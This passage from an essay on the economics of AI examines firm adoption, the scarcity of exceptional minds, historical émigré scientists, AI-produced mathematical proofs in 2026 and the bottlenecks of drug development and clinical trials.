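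All the startups had the same AI, so the control group must have lacked something else. Kim and colleagues think those founders did not know where in their firms to use it, which resembles the ignorance of the Indian mill owners. Any founder could have asked the AI for examples of other companies' methods, but the control group evidently did not ask, or did not act on the answers. A more capable system might suggest such methods without being asked.

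Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *Enterprise AI Playbook*, reached a stronger conclusion from 51 company cases, writing that the difference between success and failure "was never the AI model. It was always the organization." But the companies they compared used the same technology, so the model could hardly have explained the differences between them, and a much better model might still have helped them all.

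### Letting the AI choose and act

The Kenyan result may not hold for a better AI, which could do some of the choosing and carrying out instead of leaving both to the owner. It could get the cost of the soap from the owner before recommending a discount, or advise against one. Marsheck describes a partial example on a Chinese e-commerce site, where an AI tool used new sellers' latest performance data to select training materials for them. They earned more than sellers offered no training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the selection, but the example shows that software can do some of the choosing when it has a firm's data.

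AI may also improve the judgement of the person choosing. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI system scored 67.6 per cent on a business plan, against 60.5 per cent for those who did not. The trial had only 52 students and the result barely reached statistical significance, and a good plan does not guarantee a profitable business.

The evidence that AI can carry out narrow tasks is better. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024, in which AI did the work itself. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3 per cent. Better search and product descriptions raised them by 2 to 3 per cent, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. The chatbot probably did best because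 shoppers had previously had nobody to ask. In most of the other experiments, AI replaced people or older software that already did the job fairly well.

The retailer's managers had picked these seven uses, and its engineers had built them. Running a whole business is harder. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the Kenyan trial's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business in its office in early 2025. The model sold items at a loss, gave some away and soon lost money. Anthropic later reported that newer models, with better records of what each item had cost, had mostly stopped selling at a loss. Better judgement and better information both seem to have helped, so poor choices look like a bottleneck that AI can relieve fairly soon, at least in businesses that keep good records.

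Some startups already seem to need fewer managers. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that startups built around AI were 25 per cent smaller than others of the same age in the same industry, and their share of managers was about 15 per cent lower. Investors still valued them comparably. This is only a correlation, and valuations reflect investors' hopes as well as firms' results. These startups also had no old organisation to change, unlike a family mill with several hundred workers.

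In a mill, AI could analyse the defect records and write the maintenance schedule, but people would still have to oil the looms and label the yarn, and somebody with authority would have to let the AI spend money and give orders. Owners who would not trust a manager from outside the family might be just as reluctant to trust software, especially if customers could persuade it to give them discounts. But software would not steal yarn, and an owner can read a record of everything it did. The Indian owners delegated more once they had better records, so AI might first help these firms grow by making it safer to hire managers from outside the family.

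## Mathematics: what a sudden supply of first-rate minds did, in 1992 and in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that exceptional minds are the scarce input, because a mathematician needs little more than time, colleagues and something to write on. A Kenyan shopkeeper with a good idea, by contrast, may lack the cash to try it. The supply of exceptional minds has jumped twice, first when Soviet mathematicians moved to American universities after the Soviet Union collapsed, and again in 2026, when AI systems began to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

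### How scarce brilliant people are

Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, argued in *The Extreme Shortage of High IQ Workers* (2023) that very intelligent workers are scarce. Of the roughly 164 million people in the US labour force, about 3.7 million have an IQ above 130, which Tabarrok describes as the level of professors, physicians and attorneys. Only 164,000 are in the top one in a thousand, the level needed at the very top of chip manufacturing. They are also in demand in mathematics, business and the armed forces, and some would rather study literature or are lazy. Tabarrok guesses that the country might get 100,000 of them into jobs that use their ability. On this view, no country has enough such people to do everything, so it makes sense that the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from one Dutch firm.

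Tabarrok returned to the argument in *Physician Incomes and the Extreme Shortage of High IQ Workers* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). American physicians earn two to four times as much as those in Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden, yet physicians rank about equally high among earners in all four countries. Other highly skilled Americans must therefore earn a lot too. This suggests that skill is scarce in the United States, but it doesn't show that IQ is the scarce part.

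Cowen disagrees with his colleague, and told Patel that the returns to IQ in wages are "amazingly low". His *Studies are showing that IQ doesn’t guarantee wealth* cites a study in which people at the 75th percentile of IQ earned 10 to 16 per cent more than people at the 25th. If earnings kept rising with IQ at the same rate, someone with a one-in-a-thousand IQ would earn only about 25 to 40 per cent more than a person of average intelligence. The heads of large Swedish companies are, on average, at the 83rd percentile of IQ, which is high but well short of genius.

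Researchers disagree about whether the slope holds at the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability stopped rising above a salary of about €60,000 a year. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied over 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway, and found instead that ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Cowen reported their result in *IQ matters more at the very top* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) and noted that it fits the argument of his book *Talent* that top performers in almost any field are extremely smart.

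Cowen thinks that intelligence matters a great deal, but mainly as part of a bundle of strengths. Suppose that great success takes eight unrelated strengths, and that one person in five has each of them. Only about 420 American workers would have all eight. If AI supplied one of the strengths, workers would need only the other seven, which about 2,100 would have. These numbers are only an illustration, because real strengths tend to go together. But even if few people have the whole bundle, cheap intelligence would help everyone who lacks only intelligence.

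Wages are also a poor measure of how much intelligence contributes to growth, because employers pay for what a worker adds to their own profits, and most of the benefit of a theorem goes to people who never pay for it.

### More researchers and harder ideas

Jones built a model of growth around that unpaid benefit. One more tractor helps one farm, but a better design for tractors can help every farm at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and people produce ideas. In Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, long-run growth in income per person depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which in the end depends on population growth. A simple version is

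growth of A = c × R / A^β

where A is the level of productivity that ideas have made possible, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps growth going for ever. If it is positive, steady growth takes more and more of them.

The evidence suggests that β is well above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across products, firms and industries. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity fell in almost every other case the paper examined.

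With β = 3, a plausible value for the whole economy, a permanent tenfold increase in researchers makes productivity grow ten times as fast at first. The growth rate then falls back as ideas get harder to find, and productivity ends up about 2.15 times as high as it would otherwise be. A thousandfold increase, which Patel asked Cowen to imagine, makes productivity ten times as high. Unlike the model with weak links, this one has no ceiling, but each doubling of productivity requires eight times as many researchers.

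Cowen rejects the model for relying on a single factor. He told Patel that the world's effective population has grown a lot, yet until recently most fields became less innovative. This is weaker evidence against Jones than it sounds, because his model already includes falling research productivity. Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth of the people could have reached today's technology. Cowen said no, and argued that shrinking the population does more harm than growing it does good. The formula gives a similar result with β = 3. A tenth as many researchers would cut productivity by more than half, while ten times as many would only about double it.

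### Soviet mathematicians in America

The Soviet Union kept its mathematicians largely apart from the West for decades. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. As a result, mathematicians on the two sides specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 in statistics.

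After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, count 336 who settled in the United States. Between 1978 and 1991, these 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers each, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians. Some Americans were delighted. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might help. He then learned from a Soviet visitor that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

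To measure the wider effect, Borjas and Doran scored 29,392 American mathematicians on how closely their earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields. They compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992. This is a good comparison because hardly anyone choosing a speciality in the 1970s expected the Soviet Union to collapse.

Americans whose fields overlapped more with Soviet mathematics published less. An American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet one perfectly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work was unrelated to it, a loss equal to about a third of the average American's output of 6.8 papers. This often quoted loss of a third describes an extreme case, since the average doctoral adviser scored only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

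American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with that of the Soviet émigrés also wrote fewer highly cited papers. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré saw neither a decline nor a gain. Young mathematicians suffered most, and many stopped publishing.

Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers mathematicians in America would have published without the newcomers:

| Papers a year | Expected without the influx | By Americans | By Soviet émigrés | Total compared with expected |
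|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999, projected from earlier careers | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 |
| 1992–2008, from the comparison of fields | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 |

Neither difference in the last column is statistically significant. But the émigrés' papers made up only 4 to 6 per cent of the expected total, so the total would have risen by no more than that even if they had displaced nobody. The second estimate is consistent with a useful gain, with about two thirds of the émigrés' papers being a net addition.

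The shortage of jobs is the most likely reason for the Americans' losses. Mathematics departments that grant doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all of them refused. Journals had limited space too. Borjas and Doran found larger losses both in countries that took in more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians competed most for space in international journals.

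A count of published papers can't rise much when the journals are full, so it may miss an improvement in the mathematics itself. Borjas and Doran looked for such an improvement in citations and found a small increase that could easily be due to chance.

### German chemists and American patents

Chemistry had more room for newcomers. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors. German and Austrian universities eventually dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 26 of the 93 found work in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that American patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists.

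The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, of 71 per cent, using the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have chosen their fields based on American prospects. The effect shrinks noticeably when they allow for each field's earlier trend, so its exact size is uncertain.

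Inventors who already worked in the émigrés' fields did not patent more, which matches the experience of American mathematicians. The increase in patenting came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the fields in the study. Before 1933, Americans had been less inclined to enter the émigrés' fields than other fields, but afterwards they were more inclined to, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Inventors who worked with the émigrés were still exceptionally productive in the 1950s.

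Money probably explains much of the contrast with mathematics. A company that expected to profit from a new compound could hire another chemist, and the patent office didn't limit the number of patents it granted. Mathematics departments had almost no new posts, so hiring an émigré often meant that a young American had to look for a job elsewhere.

### The proofs of 2026

An AI system doesn't need a university post, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. AI systems have also improved quickly at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version that month, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

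On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the count of prime numbers up to a given size can differ from a smooth formula. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

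Three days later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links, such as cables between towns, that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in linear time, so a network with twice as many possible links takes about twice as long. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

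These results are strong evidence that a shortage of first-rate thinking was holding mathematics back. Able people had worked on these famous problems for decades, and the problems were solved soon after better thinking became available. This supports Tabarrok and is also compatible with Cowen's emphasis on quality, since millions of mediocre mathematicians would probably not have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

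AI has been more inventive in some areas of mathematics than in others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

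### Checking, reading and choosing

Readers are now scarcer than papers. From 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). Spending ten minutes on each of those papers would require more than 40 people working full time.

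Even excellent work can be forgotten quickly. In a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson wrote that Yupan Liu's AI-assisted result on what quantum computers can verify would have been among the best of 2025. Days after it appeared, Aaronson had almost forgotten it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts a similar problem across the economy. In its model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking the result doesn't fall in the same way, because it depends on experts' pay and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. Firms then face growing pressure to use unchecked work, and hidden errors build up.

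In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the work of checking AI output a "verification tax". He contrasts two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents, whose answers are easy to judge, by about 14 per cent. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects became about 19 per cent slower with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so their result is a poor guide to current models. But unchecked errors still get through. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers noticed.

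Mathematics has an unusually good way to check new results. In the language Lean, an author writes out every step of a proof. A small program then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. People must still check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, but these are usually a tiny part of the text. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about eight years to read at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

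Long proofs used to be much harder to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls, that relied on heavy computer calculation. A panel of referees checked it for years and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check completely, which took until 2014.

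A proof checked in Lean can be trusted but still be hard to understand. A much shorter version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), but it still has 76,000 lines, or about 1,500 printed pages. Mathematicians will want to know why the hypothesis is true, partly because the reason may help with other problems, and for now working that out takes human time.

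Somebody also has to choose what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy choice because mathematicians had wanted to settle it for more than a century. But countless true statements interest nobody, and AI can now prove many of them. FrontierMath is little help in judging whether AI chooses well, because it supplies the problems. Models may learn to choose too, but until then the field depends on people with good judgement, who usually acquire it by doing research when young. Frey warns that firms may lose the expertise they need for checking if they stop training juniors. Mathematics departments could make the same mistake, and the mathematicians who left after 1992 were the young ones.

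Few other kinds of work have anything like Lean, which checks proofs by machine. Programmers can test software automatically, but the tests miss some errors, and no program can prove that a legal strategy or a diagnosis is right. Checking will therefore probably limit most office work for longer than it limited mathematics, where machine-checked proof has removed that bottleneck.

### Why GDP has not moved

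The November proofs are too recent to affect any published growth figure, but they would be hard to detect in GDP even later. GDP values most things at their market price, and anyone can use a theorem for free. The US national accounts value much research by what it cost. So a proof that AI finds cheaply could add less to measured output than one that takes a department ten years.

Useful mathematics can also take decades to reach a product. Borjas and Doran mention Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in data. Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published them in 1960, and the compact disc players that relied on them went on sale in 1982.

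The two November results may have few direct uses. Number theorists had long ago worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to work only if a generalised version of the hypothesis held. Programmers adopted a randomised form of the test and accepted a tiny chance of error. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a spanning-tree algorithm that exceeds linear time only by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build, so a telephone company would hardly notice the November improvement.

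Mathematics is also a tiny part of the economy. If 6,000 university mathematicians cost $200,000 each a year, the total is $1.2 billion, or about 0.004 per cent of US GDP. By the ceiling formula, doing their work for free would add almost nothing to output. A large effect would have to come from better ideas for other industries, as in Jones's model, or from the same AI systems doing other kinds of research. Most of that research needs more than thought. For example, drug developers have to run experiments, which can be weak links in Benjamin Jones's model of research, and AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

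## New medicines: experiments, trials and approval

The only way to find out whether a medicine works is to give it to people and wait, whereas a computer can check a finished mathematical proof. Human trials account for most of the cost and time of developing a drug. Drug development is therefore a good test of how much can be gained from better thinking when experiments remain slow.

### From a target to an approved drug

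Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, adjust it until it is potent and stable enough to use, and test it in cells and animals. These steps often take three to six years. The company then needs permission to test the drug in people, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

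| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, in tens of people | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | First real test of whether the drug works, often in 100 to 300 patients | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | Comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Review | The regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug | 1.3 years | 92% |

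The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) and cover 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. The times are averages from a 2021 study by the trade group BIO and its partners. Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7 per cent chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market. The often-quoted figure of one in ten was about right when researchers published the first of these studies in 2014.

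Clinical development of new medicines took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that trials lasted longer and the gaps between consecutive trials grew by three months.

The revenue from each successful drug also has to cover the cost of many failures. By 2010 companies were spending an average of $2.17 billion on research for every new drug, according to a 2012 paper by the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues, cited in Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. Phase III trials account for 35 per cent of all research and development costs and 60 per cent of the cost of clinical trials (Seiffert 2016).

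### Eroom's law

The 2012 paper *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* is best known for a graph showing that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a fall of roughly a hundredfold. Scannell and his colleagues called this Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

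The paper proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to compete with all the good old ones, most of which are now cheap. The paper compares this with a music business in which every new song must beat the Beatles and the Beatles' records are free.
- Regulators tighten the rules after a safety disaster and rarely loosen them afterwards.
- Companies added staff and projects because they assumed that more spending would bring more drugs.
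- Companies came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, which may predict effects in patients worse than older methods did.

In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell attributes the decline mainly to old drugs and poor screening, and argues that each problem makes the other worse. For diseases where laboratory tests predict patients' responses well, such as bacterial infections, companies found good drugs decades ago. Their patents have expired, and generic copies now fill over 90 per cent of American prescriptions. Research money has therefore moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the laboratory tests are poor.

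On this account, companies have plenty of ideas for drugs but lack a reliable way to tell which are good before they pay for a trial. Testing more candidates is a weak substitute for a more accurate test. Suppose a laboratory test's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how well drugs work in patients. A company that tests 1,000 candidates and picks the best scorer can expect a drug about 1.3 standard deviations better than average. Testing 10,000 candidates raises that to 1.5, while improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 1.6 with only 1,000 candidates.

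That would explain why the output of drug research fell even as DNA sequencing and other tools became thousands of times cheaper. It also fits the modest recovery since 2010, when yearly approvals in the United States roughly doubled. Many of the new drugs treat rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, so each helps fewer patients. Researchers can build better laboratory tests for these diseases.

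In 2023 Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because it needs data that resemble the real problem and the data on the hardest diseases are bad. AI has improved enormously since then, so his description of it as pattern recognition is out of date. His point about data holds up better, since a brilliant chemist can still be misled by a bad mouse experiment. Companies also have less incentive to improve laboratory tests than to make new molecules, because they can patent a molecule, but competitors can learn from a better test without paying for it. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on tests that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. If AI only made molecules cheaper, it could make that glut worse.

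### Benjamin Jones's model of research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones), offers a way to calculate how much AI could speed up a field. Jones treats research as many tasks, from choosing a question to running a centrifuge, and combines them into a rate of progress with the same formula used earlier for the output of a whole economy. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which again depends on σ.

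If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by

[1 − s + s·λ^(−(1 − σ))]^(−1/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of research spending that goes to machines. For a small improvement this is simple: a rise of 1 per cent in machine intelligence speeds up progress by s per cent. About two thirds of research spending goes on people, so s is at most about a third, and machines that are 10 per cent better speed up research by only about 3 per cent.

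Each further improvement in the machines speeds up research by less. With σ = 0.5, machines ten times as good make research 1.7 times as fast, and infinitely good machines make it 2.25 times as fast. The ceiling formula for the whole economy would give only 1.5 for the same share and σ. Benjamin Jones's figure is higher because he assumes a laboratory can move the money it saves on machine tasks to its other tasks, which then also grow by half.

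Even a factor of 2.25 is too high, because a third of the budget also pays for microscopes, buildings and electricity. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence would speed up research by a factor of 1.44.

The gains become much larger when AI also takes over work that people do now. At σ = 0.5, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the fraction of today's research budget spent on tasks AI cannot do. AI reaches this limit only if it is infinitely good at everything else.

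| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up if AI also does all the machine tasks | Greatest speed-up if AI does half the machine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| A quarter | 4 | 2.25 |
| Half | 9 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 225 | 18 |

Applied to medicines, Seiffert's cost figures imply that clinical trials account for about 58 per cent of research spending. If AI did everything else perfectly and at no cost, and companies spent the savings on more trials, progress would be about three times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to do nearly half of the trial work. It could plausibly do some of this, because trials involve a lot of paperwork and data checking.

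The value of σ is the weakest part of this calculation. Benjamin Jones takes it from his research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the median field has a σ of about 0.5. But that study compared teams of people with stronger and weaker members, and didn't measure how well an AI system could replace an animal experiment. Jones also points to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It solved an important part of drug design almost completely but didn't speed up drug design as a whole very much.

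### Faster discovery and better candidates

A simple timing example gives similar grounds for pessimism. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients, three of them for discovery, then instant discovery would cut the wait to seven years, making the process about 1.4 times as fast. Patients would get each drug three years earlier, but the number of drugs approved each year would not rise in the long run if companies ran the same number of trials with the same success rate.

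However, AI could also find better drug candidates. At a success rate of 10 per cent, a company has to put an average of ten drugs into trials to get one approved. If AI doubled the rate to 20 per cent, the company would need only five, so the same spending on trials could produce up to twice as many medicines, although each would still take seven years.

How much this saves depends on where the failures disappear. Chancellor's success rates imply the following numbers of trial programmes for each approved drug:

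| Change in success rates | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase I rises from 47% to 75% | 9.4 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase II doubles, from 28% to 56% | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Phase III rises from 55% to 90% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

Doubling the Phase II success rate doubles the overall success rate, but companies still run two Phase III programmes for every approval. Since Phase III accounts for 60 per cent of trial costs, the trial cost per approval falls by about a fifth. Raising the Phase III success rate to 90 per cent cuts that cost by almost two fifths, although the overall success rate rises less.

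The first evidence concerns Phase I, where raising the success rate saves least. Roland (2026), on the IQVIA Institute's blog, reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar companies' other programmes. The molecules may be better, or the companies may be less strict about which ones they advance. Large companies now use Phase I to weed out drugs that show little sign of working, and Chancellor attributes the fall in Phase I success, from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to under 40 per cent, largely to this stricter approach.

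Roland notes that the AI-enabled drugs then did as well in Phase II as their rivals, which would have been unlikely if companies had let weak candidates advance. But the group is small, and too few of its drugs have finished Phase III to judge their success there. Industry-wide success rates have not changed.

### Fifty years of biology in five

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects far more than a factor of three. He predicts that powerful AI will bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The AI he has in mind would do nearly everything biologists do, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out.

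Amodei thinks a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for over half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as CRISPR, which lets researchers edit genes. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. He concludes that someone clever enough could already make many more such discoveries, and that AI could work on hundreds at once.

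The delay in discovering CRISPR is evidence that thinking was scarce. But it is easier to spot a missed opportunity afterwards than to pick it out at the time from thousands of bacterial oddities that led nowhere. Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and cells can only grow so fast. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Robots could shorten lab work, but not the weeks a tumour takes to grow in a mouse.

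Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. A trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a drug cuts the death rate from 20 to 18 per cent. If the drug cuts the rate to 10 per cent, about 200 patients per group are enough, which makes the trial much cheaper.

Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a trial with a better chance of success is not necessarily shorter. Osteoporosis, the thinning of bones with age, has an unusually good animal test, and 83.7 per cent of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with about 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500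 million to $1 billion.

The osteoporosis example shows that a reliable drug can still need a slow trial. It is less clear that the cost of trials drove companies away, because the effective generic drugs already available could also have discouraged them, as Scannell's account suggests.

Teslo's better evidence on investment comes from cancer. The FDA bases about 92 per cent of its blood cancer approvals on surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for survival, such as whether a tumour has shrunk. For solid tumours, the share is only about half. A 2015 study found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending, and estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent. Shorter trials may therefore increase the number of drug candidates as well as produce results sooner.

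In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen describes the bottleneck as the rate of approval. This is hard to defend if approval means only the FDA's review, because the agency approves about nine in ten of the drugs that companies submit, and the review takes just over one year of the roughly ten that a drug spends in clinical development. But the FDA also decides what evidence companies must collect, which affects the length of almost every trial. Cowen's claim is much stronger if approval includes those requirements, although it is hard to tell which of them would be necessary anyway for biological reasons.

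### The Covid vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 governments removed most of the usual delays at once. The dates for Moderna's vaccine show which steps still took time:

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the virus's published genome | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and testing in animals | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
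| Phase III trial, up to the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so a more intelligent designer could have saved at most two days. But those two days understate the thinking involved, because researchers had already spent years learning how to deliver mRNA and stabilise the spike proteins of related viruses.

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, began in May 2020. It saved time mainly with money, which could speed up development without anyone inventing a better vaccine. A company normally waits for the results of one trial before it pays for the next, and doesn't build a factory for a drug that may fail. Warp Speed paid companies to run trials close together and to make millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It also promised to buy the doses.

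The FDA reviewed Moderna's Covid vaccine in 18 days instead of the usual ten months or more, which suggests that most of a normal review is spent waiting for busy staff. This review was for emergency authorisation, and full approval followed in January 2022. The FDA had asked for at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers, which probably added a few weeks.

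Biology determined how long the Phase III trial took. Its 30,000 volunteers needed two injections four weeks apart, and then the researchers had to wait for some of them to catch Covid. There were 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. The wait was short because Covid was spreading quickly and because the vaccine worked so well that 196 cases were enough to show it, as Amodei's argument predicts.

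Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. But two months after Moderna finished its design, the first volunteer had only just received a dose. To approve the vaccine in May, two months after that dose, regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels in a few dozen people. Deliberately infecting young volunteers could have given a faster answer than waiting for trial participants to catch the virus naturally, but doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill. Early approval or deliberate infection might have saved many lives, but either would have replaced some evidence with judgement. AI could make such judgements safer if it learned to predict from antibody levels how well a vaccine protects people.

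The usual way of organising trials was also wasteful. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled over 11,000 hospital patients in about three months by keeping its forms short and recruiting through ordinary hospitals. In June 2020 it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Many smaller trials elsewhere recruited too few people to produce an answer.

It would be hard to treat every drug this way. Warp Speed concentrated billions of dollars and the FDA's attention on a handful of vaccines, and volunteers were plentiful because everyone was at risk. AI could help match patients with trials, as Teslo suggests, but if there were ten times as many drugs for a rare cancer, their trials would still have to recruit from the same few patients.

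### AI-designed drugs and proteins

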